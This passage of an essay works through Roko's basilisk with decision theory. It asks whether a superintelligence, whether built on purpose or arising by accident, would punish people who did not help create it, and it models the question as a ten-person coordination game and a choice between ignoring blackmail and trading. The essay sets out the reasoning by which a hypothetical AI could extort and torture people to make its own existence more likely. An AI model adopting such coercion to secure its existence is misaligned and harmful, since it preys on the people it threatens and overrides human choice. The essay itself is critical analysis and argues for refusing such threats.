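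Schwarz's case shows that, under functional decision theory, an agent's decision can affect whether the agent exists even if nobody predicted that decision. But this depends on the father and son making the same decision about the same question. Suppose an earlier AI system builds a superintelligence that shares its decision function. The earlier system decides whether to build a successor, while the superintelligence decides whether to punish people. The superintelligence's decision about punishment could affect the earlier system's choice only if the earlier system considered it beforehand, which would mean predicting its successor.

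So a punishment policy can affect whether an agent exists only if somebody or something anticipated the policy. That doesn't have to be a creator. The engineer who finds a dangerous software fault could anticipate what the resulting superintelligence would do to him for repairing the fault, even though nobody planned to create that superintelligence. If no one anticipated the policy, s is zero, and the policy is worth −pk to the agent however much influence people had. This can also happen with a planned superintelligence, if its makers and the public all misjudge what it will do.

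### One policy for every origin

An updateless agent might have a reason to punish people even when nobody could have affected its creation. It decides how to act while setting aside some of what it knows, including how it was created. An agent created by accident could therefore punish non-helpers for the sake of a counterpart that people might have created on purpose.

In Slate Star Codex's extension of the story of God's coin, a poor man asks a rich man for money. The poor man says that before God decided which of them would be rich, he had resolved to give to the other man if he became the rich one, provided the other man would have done the same. The rich man can no longer gain anything by agreeing, but he might give the money anyway, because a policy of giving would have looked good to him before he knew whether he would be rich or poor.

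The accidental superintelligence is in the position of the rich man. Suppose that, setting aside what it knows about its history, it considers a deliberate origin and an accidental one equally likely. In a deliberate project, a target's help would raise its chance of existing by one in a million. In an accident, her help would make no difference. The average δ is then

½ × 0.000001 + ½ × 0 = 0.0000005,

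or 5 in 10 million. If the earlier assumptions hold under both origins, the policy needs an average δ of only about 5 in 100 million. The average is ten times higher than that. If the agent has to follow a single rule under both origins, it should choose to punish, and it will then punish people even when it knows that it arose by accident. It would reach the same conclusion as long as at least 5 percent of its possible origins were deliberate.

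This is the strongest reply to the objection about origin, because it gives the accidental agent a reason to punish people even though nobody could have helped it.

However, the agent can treat a deliberate origin differently from an accidental one. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which an agent chooses a policy that assigns an act to each thing it might observe. One such policy is to punish non-helpers if a deliberate project created the agent and to punish no one if it arose by accident. If the project's potential helpers respond to this policy as well as they would to one that punishes in both cases, the agent gains just as much from the threat and avoids the losses from punishing people who could not have helped. An updateless agent should then exempt those people.

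Targets might not respond as well to a threat that exempts them if the agent is created by accident, because they may not know whether it will be created on purpose or by accident. If half of the agent's chance of existing comes from accidents, the exemption halves a target's expected loss, so the woman who would pay up to $5,000 to avoid punishment would now pay only up to $2,500. If helping required $3,000, she would help an agent that always punishes but not one that makes the exemption.

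Losing even a few helpers can outweigh what the exemption saves. With the figures above, punishing everyone becomes the better policy if the exemption stops more than about one in twenty of the targets who would otherwise have helped. So an accidental superintelligence might do better without the exemption, but only if its targets are unsure how it will arise. Donors to an open project know the attempt is deliberate, so an exemption for accidents does little to reassure them. People who have no idea how a superintelligence will arise are more likely to be influenced by the exemption, but they also tend to know the least about what the superintelligence would count as help.

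To have a reason to punish people, the accidental agent must also care whether its deliberately created counterpart exists. If a delivery company accidentally produces a paperclip maximiser, the maximiser has no reason to punish people for the sake of a benevolent AI that would have made very few paperclips. It should consider only the origins that would have produced an agent with the same goal. Hardly anybody would build a paperclip maximiser on purpose, so deliberate creation could easily account for less than 5 percent of those origins.

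The share could be much higher if developers can't choose their systems' goals. A laboratory that sets out to build a superintelligence might produce one with the same strange goal as the delivery company's system, especially if both use similar training methods. The rejoinder is therefore more convincing for superintelligences whose goals developers can't choose.

Agents with different goals might also trade. A Slate Star Codex essay describes a superintelligence that spares a small civilisation because another superintelligence, in a different universe, turns an uninhabited star into paperclips for it. A paperclip maximiser created by accident could perhaps punish people on behalf of a superintelligence created on purpose, in return for paperclips. But each would have to predict the other accurately without any contact, and the one created on purpose would have to value the extra deterrence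 enough to make the paperclips. The essay is an April Fools' Day speculation and does not estimate how often such a bargain would be possible.

The deepest disagreement is whether an agent should set aside what it knows. Schwarz thinks the circumstances leading up to a choice are generally irrelevant to which option is right. He thinks a player who can see $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another should take both, even though people who reason this way seldom find the million there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaving the $1,000 may look strange but works, because predictors put the million in the box for people who would leave the $1,000.

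*Defending Functional Decision Theory* considers a harsher case, called Bomb. An agent can take the left-hand box for free or pay $100 to take the right-hand box. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. The agent can see that the bomb is there. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand box anyway and dies. The defence is that this policy saves $100 in almost every case and is fatal in only one in a trillion trillion. A critic would reply that an agent who can see the bomb has no reason to care how well the policy does in the other cases.

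The accidental superintelligence has much less to lose than someone facing a bomb, but its reasoning is similar. It knows that nobody could have helped create it, and it punishes non-helpers because of a situation it knows it isn't in.

Philosophers have not settled whether functional decision theory is correct. Schwarz wrote his criticisms as a referee for a journal that rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and the philosopher William MacAskill calls his own *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* "pretty negative". But Levinstein and Soares later defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Their 2020 paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presents new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory and argues that functional decision theory handles them.

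Being updateless about one's own existence is also harder to justify than being updateless about a coin flip. Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly from precommitment. They say that if an agent with advance notice would have bound itself to do something, it should act as though it had. The hitchhiker could have wanted to bind himself while he was still in the desert, but a superintelligence could not have wanted to bind itself before it existed.

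Slate Star Codex avoids this problem by asking what a person designing an AI would want it to do when God asks for the $5. A planned superintelligence could adopt its designer's point of view in the same way, although the designer might not want it to torture his neighbours. An accidental superintelligence had no designer, so it would have to imagine a point of view from before it existed and estimate how likely a deliberate origin looked from there. There may be no correct estimate, yet it would have a reason to punish people if it settled on 50 percent and not if it settled on 1 percent.

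## What follows if people refuse to build it

David Gerard told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates, and Roko sided with the mob. This defence works best against a planned superintelligence, because a mob can stop a project if it knows where the project is, but can't stop an accident that nobody sees coming. If the agent is created deliberately, there is a project that people can be threatened into helping, but they can also defeat the threat by not building the agent.

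*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that people often misread Roko's post as an appeal for donations because they confuse asserting a conditional (if people build this AI, it will punish those who gave too little) with arguing for its second half. It adds that sites describing the argument as a way to raise money never cite anyone who used it that way.

Roko's remedy was milder than the mob's, since he wanted the institute to continue with a different goal. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky later defending himself in similar terms, saying that if he had ever expected a particular design to torture people, he "would just build a different AI instead". But this works only if the makers can choose the AI's goals. If they have to grow a system and find out its goals afterwards, they can be sure of avoiding a punishing agent only by building no superintelligence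 at all, which would also mean giving up any benevolent one they might have made.

### What one person can change

In early 2026, LessWrong user Horosphere started a thread asking for one clear reason why acausal threats don't work, and it includes a long exchange about refusing to build the AI. Another user suggested that the popular version of the worry is about what other people will do. Each person fears that others will build an AI that punishes non-helpers, so she joins in to protect herself, although everyone would be better off if nobody built it.

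This user found the worry somewhat silly, because people would first have to agree to build an AI that punishes non-helpers rather than another kind. That would take a lot of coordination on an outcome hardly anyone wants, and people who could manage it could presumably also agree to build nothing. The user contrasted this with an AI that kills everyone, including its makers, which would be worse but should be easier to ban because nobody gains by building it while others hold back. An AI that extorts help has to spare its helpers, which sets people against one another.

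Horosphere worried that even if people didn't choose to build a punishing AI, almost any superintelligence could be expected to want its own existence to have been as likely as possible. The other user replied that wanting this doesn't imply extortion. Horosphere said that preventing the AI's creation seemed impossible, but that a person could still influence whether it had an incentive to hurt them. The other user answered that these are the same thing, so someone who can't affect the creation can't affect the incentive either.

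In the model with one target, this is right if the target's influence, δ, is exactly zero. The agent then gains nothing by threatening her, whether or not she would give in. But someone who can't prevent the agent from existing may still be able to affect how likely it is to exist. If her help would make the agent even very slightly more likely, δ is above zero, and the agent's incentive to threaten her also depends on her responsiveness, *s*. She can then remove that incentive by being someone who would not give in.

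So Horosphere was right that the two don't always go together, but this is a reason to refuse. Giving in may protect a person from the punishment, but the threat is worth making because people give in.

Horosphere and the other user also discussed whether refusing to build the agent would be enough, since an abstract computation might in some sense examine people's motives even if nobody ever ran it. The other user thought there were too many such computations for any one to matter, and Horosphere answered that somebody would probably build this one.

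### A game with ten people

In an invented game, ten people decide separately whether to help create a superintelligence that punishes non-helpers. Each helper loses 5. If at least three help, the superintelligence comes into existence and each person who refused loses 100. If fewer than three help, it never exists and cannot punish anyone.

If all ten people refuse, nobody loses anything. A single helper would lose 5 and couldn't create the agent alone, so nobody has a reason to change her mind. Three people helping together would create the agent, but each would still be 5 worse off than if everyone had refused.

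If all ten help, each loses 5. A person who stops helping loses 100, because the other nine still create the agent. So nobody has a reason to change her mind here either, although all ten would prefer that nobody had helped. They can stop safely only if at least eight stop at once, leaving no more than two helpers.

No mixture of helpers and refusers is stable. With four helpers, the other six face a loss of 100 and would each rather help. With three helpers, any one of them could prevent the agent from being built by stopping, and would be better off by 5.

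*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which fear of what others will do forces even cooperative people to give in. The ten people are in a better position, because each of them benefits from helping only if at least three others help, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting whatever the other player does. If the ten trust one another to refuse, none of them has a reason to help.

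People who refuse need to trust each other quite a lot. A person should refuse as long as she thinks there is less than a 5 percent chance that three or more of the other nine will help. If each of them has an independent 5 percent chance of panicking and helping, the chance that at least three do is below 1 percent, so she should refuse. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 5.3 percent, which is just enough to make helping the better choice. Refusal can therefore collapse even when everyone expects nearly all the others to refuse.

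Suppose ten people are helping to create the agent, and it would punish only refusers whose help would have made a difference. If one person refused and the other nine created it anyway, her help would have made no difference, so the agent would not punish her. The same is true of each of the ten. They could stop one by one without fear until three were left, and any of those three could then prevent the agent by stopping too. The agent can keep all ten helping only with a blanket rule that also punishes people who could not have changed the outcome alone.

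The superintelligence might have a reason to adopt a rule that treats all ten people alike, because together they decide whether it exists. So the claim that a person who can't affect its creation can't affect its incentive holds for a single target considered separately, but it can fail for a member of such a group.

### If the agent might arise anyway

So far, no one is punished if everyone refuses. Now let *a* be the probability that the agent comes into existence even though fewer than three people help, and then punishes everyone who did not help. A person who refuses has an expected loss of 100*a* even if everyone else refuses too. If she helps, she still loses 5, but the agent does not punish her, even though her help did not create it.

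| How many of the other nine help | Loss if she helps | Expected loss if she refuses, a = 0 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If *a* is 0.01, a person who refuses along with everyone else has an expected loss of 1. This is less than the 5 she would lose by helping, so universal refusal is stable. If *a* is 0.1, her expected loss is 10, and she does better by helping, whatever the others do. All ten will then help, and the agent will certainly exist. The threshold is *a* = 0.05, where the expected harm equals what she loses by helping.

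The possibility that a superintelligence could arise by accident can make its threat stronger for the people it targets. The objection about origin treats that possibility as a weakness in the threat, because people can't help with something that nobody is trying to do. But if the superintelligence needs helpers to exist, ten people who trust one another can agree not to build it and ignore the threat. That agreement no longer protects them if it might also emerge from somebody's delivery software.

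An agent created by accident undermines refusal only if it would punish non-helpers. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20 percent. If half of the agents that could arise this way would punish non-helpers, then *a*, the chance that an accident produces a punishing agent, is 0.1 and refusal breaks down. If one in twenty would, *a* is 0.01 and refusal holds. If none would, *a* is zero however likely an accident is.

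An agent that exempted people whenever it arose by accident would also bring *a* down to zero, and all ten could then safely refuse.

The figure of 100 is also low for torture by a superintelligence. If the harm were 100,000, refusal would break down at *a* = 0.00005, or one chance in 20,000. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that even a 0.1 percent chance is too high to ignore, since nothing matters more to a person in sufficiently painful torture than making it stop. If the harm has no upper limit, any chance above zero is enough. But the same reasoning would apply to a rival agent that tortures people for helping, and she can't obey both. One commenter on the essay replied that an outcome has to be likely enough as well as bad enough.

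People who give in from fear would presumably like the agent to count them as helpers without bringing it closer to existing. In the game, the first two helpers manage this because the agent needs three. Horosphere looked for a similar option and wondered whether a superintelligence might reward creators who made it less specific to Earth and more like the superintelligences other civilisations would build. This could please it without increasing the risk of human extinction. An agent that anticipated this would have little reason to reward help that did not make it more likely to exist.

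The ten people could also make refusing the better choice again by changing the numbers. If they made accidents rarer, for example by limiting computing power, and *a* fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the expected harm would be 4 and refusing would be better. Or they could fine anyone who helps. With a fine of 6, a helper loses 11 in total, which is more than the expected harm of 10. Gerard's mob would have a similar effect by making work at an institute less attractive.

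One user in the 2026 thread claimed to have already committed to a stricter version, siding against agents that harm others for leverage and against anyone who helps them. Horosphere replied that this would matter more coming from a superintelligence, and asked whether there might be an endless hierarchy of enforcers, each punishing the ones below. The first user expected the cooperating agents to be stronger, because "prevent this kind of harm" is a simpler aim for many agents to agree on than any particular reason for threatening people. That seems plausible, but nobody in the thread argued for it in detail.

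### Ignoring blackmail as a policy

A person can also refuse without relying on others to do the same. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, under the decision theories he helped develop, rational agents ignore blackmail, including threats to punish somebody for ignoring an earlier threat. Such agents can still accept trades that benefit both sides.

If the superintelligence knows that a target will ignore its threat, *s* is zero, and threatening her can only waste resources. This is true whether people build the superintelligence or it arises by accident. Ignoring threats can therefore protect her when collective refusal can't, because it removes the motive to threaten her even if the superintelligence is certain to exist.

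The advice to ignore blackmail seems to contradict the game, where she should give in when *a* is 0.1. Each side would like the other to adapt, and the two cases differ in which side does. In the game, people respond to an agent whose policy is fixed, while the advice assumes that the agent responds to a person whose policy is fixed.

One participant in the 2026 thread told Horosphere that there is no objective answer to whether acausal extortion works, because people choose whether to act on such threats and, by doing so, whether to create the incentive. Horosphere asked whether a person always has that choice.

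The agent might try to commit itself to punishing refusal. As another LessWrong commenter pointed out, it can do this even after the target has made her decision, as long as it hasn't yet learned what she decided. Suppose she writes her decision on a piece of paper and locks it in a box. If the agent binds itself to punish refusal before it opens the box, it can't back down when it reads that she refused.

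But she can do the same to the agent by resolving to refuse before she works out what it will do. If both commit this way, she is punished and the agent wastes its resources, so being able to commit isn't enough for either side to win. Whether the agent should take that risk depends on how many targets it expects to give in. A general habit of refusing therefore protects people better than one person's decision to refuse.

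### Telling blackmail from trade

Someone who wants to accept trades and ignore blackmail has to be able to tell them apart. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a newcomer's question on LessWrong, describes acausal trade as two agents simulating each other to predict what the other will do. In extortion, by contrast, one agent uses a negative incentive to influence the other. A commenter quoted on Horosphere's page called the two "indistinguishable in pure logic", because in both, one agent treats the other better for doing what it wants.

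Whether an incentive is negative depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can depend on how the agent came to exist. Suppose each person who helps create a superintelligence gives up 5, and the superintelligence gives each helper a benefit worth 20 and everyone else nothing. If it would never have existed without their help, this is a trade. The same rule is a threat if the superintelligence would have arisen by accident and given everyone the 20 anyway, because it then withholds a benefit that non-helpers would otherwise have received.

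Torture is an easier case because it leaves non-helpers worse off no matter how the agent came to exist. A person can therefore reject the threat without knowing how to classify every offer.

An extortionist could still try to disguise blackmail as a trade. If an agent enjoyed torturing people and would otherwise have tortured everyone, sparing those who helped would count as a favour, and perhaps as a fair trade. Another agent might acquire that taste on purpose so that it could offer to spare people in return for help. It would be sensible to treat this as blackmail too, because the agent became cruel in order to influence people. But a person who knows very little about a future superintelligence can't easily find out why it is cruel.

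One commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* thought that people frightened by the story had got a bad deal, and that they should demand that the AI go to great lengths to please them or else build a paperclip maximiser to spite it. By Yudkowsky's rule, the AI should ignore this threat too, since threatening to build something out of spite is also blackmail. The commenter was joking, but people who are building an agent deliberately can withhold something it wants, so they could reasonably ask for good terms before they help. If the agent is going to arise by accident, people have nothing to bargain with.

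### Whether it can be too late to refuse

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* addresses readers who have already thought hard about the threat and fear they have crossed a "logical event horizon". They may have learned too late that they should have committed to refusing, and according to the essay, they probably cannot escape by "postcommitting". Horosphere described uneasily dismissing the threat on causal grounds at first, then finding that it made sense after learning about functional decision theory.

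If the agent is an accurate predictor, a person shouldn't need to commit to refusing before she thinks about the threat. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has never heard of the puzzle can think for an hour, take only the opaque box and find the million there, because the predictor foresaw her choice. Similarly, if a woman thinks about the threat for years and then refuses, an agent that predicted her correctly would have known that it could not influence her. This applies whether the agent was created on purpose or by accident.

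The worry is more serious if the agent can't predict individuals and judges them as a group. The essay suggests that no one can easily escape by declaring herself different from everyone else the argument disturbs, some of whom will probably act on it. Suppose there are a million such people and one in a hundred gives in. The agent might find it worthwhile to threaten all of them, and one woman's refusal changes the proportion who give in by only one in a million. She may then be among the 990,000 it punishes, however firmly she refused.

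She would be in the same danger if she had committed to refusing before she heard of the threat. Her refusal also counts for more if other people reason as she does. If functional decision theory is correct, she should treat herself as choosing for everyone whose decision depends on the same reasoning. An agent whose threat relies on such links between decisions can hardly deny that its targets' decisions are linked too.

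*Worrying less about acausal extortion* advises people not to pursue the question this far. It says that if the threat were dangerous in some unusual case, thinking about it would presumably do more harm than good, and that otherwise worrying is mostly a waste of time. That is good advice for someone who hasn't started thinking about the threat, and someone who has can still follow it by refusing to comply without first settling every argument, since a policy of ignoring threats doesn't require studying each one.

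### What giving in invites

Giving in can also lead to more threats. In the 2026 thread, Interstice compared it to paying the Danegeld, the tribute English kings paid to Viking raiders, who tended to come back for more. If a person obeys the agents keenest on extortion, other agents have a reason to threaten her too. Interstice thought the safest course was not to act on any particular threat.

In the game with *a* = 0.1, a person who gives in loses 5 and avoids an expected loss of 10, so giving in is better if she faces only one demand. But suppose giving in attracts further agents with similar demands, while refusing attracts none. If she expects more than one further demand and would give in to them all, she expects to lose more than 10 in total, so she should refuse the first.

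The first agent can also ask for more. If it knows she will pay up to 10 to avoid the threat, it has no reason to settle for 5. Roko's AI wanted all of its donors' disposable income.

Horosphere accepted that defiance was better, other things being equal, but thought that giving in might be unavoidable if the punishment was terrible enough. Horosphere also wrote about being unwilling, because of the threat, to contribute to alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), even if able to. This is some evidence that fear of a future superintelligence can change what people do, though a bluff would have had the same effect.

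The warning about further demands applies whether these agents are created on purpose or by accident, but it depends on how many could exist. If only one superintelligence could ever exist and its demand were fixed, giving in would attract no further demands, leaving only the original threat to consider. If several could exist, an accidental one could exploit a person's record of giving in just as well as a planned one could.
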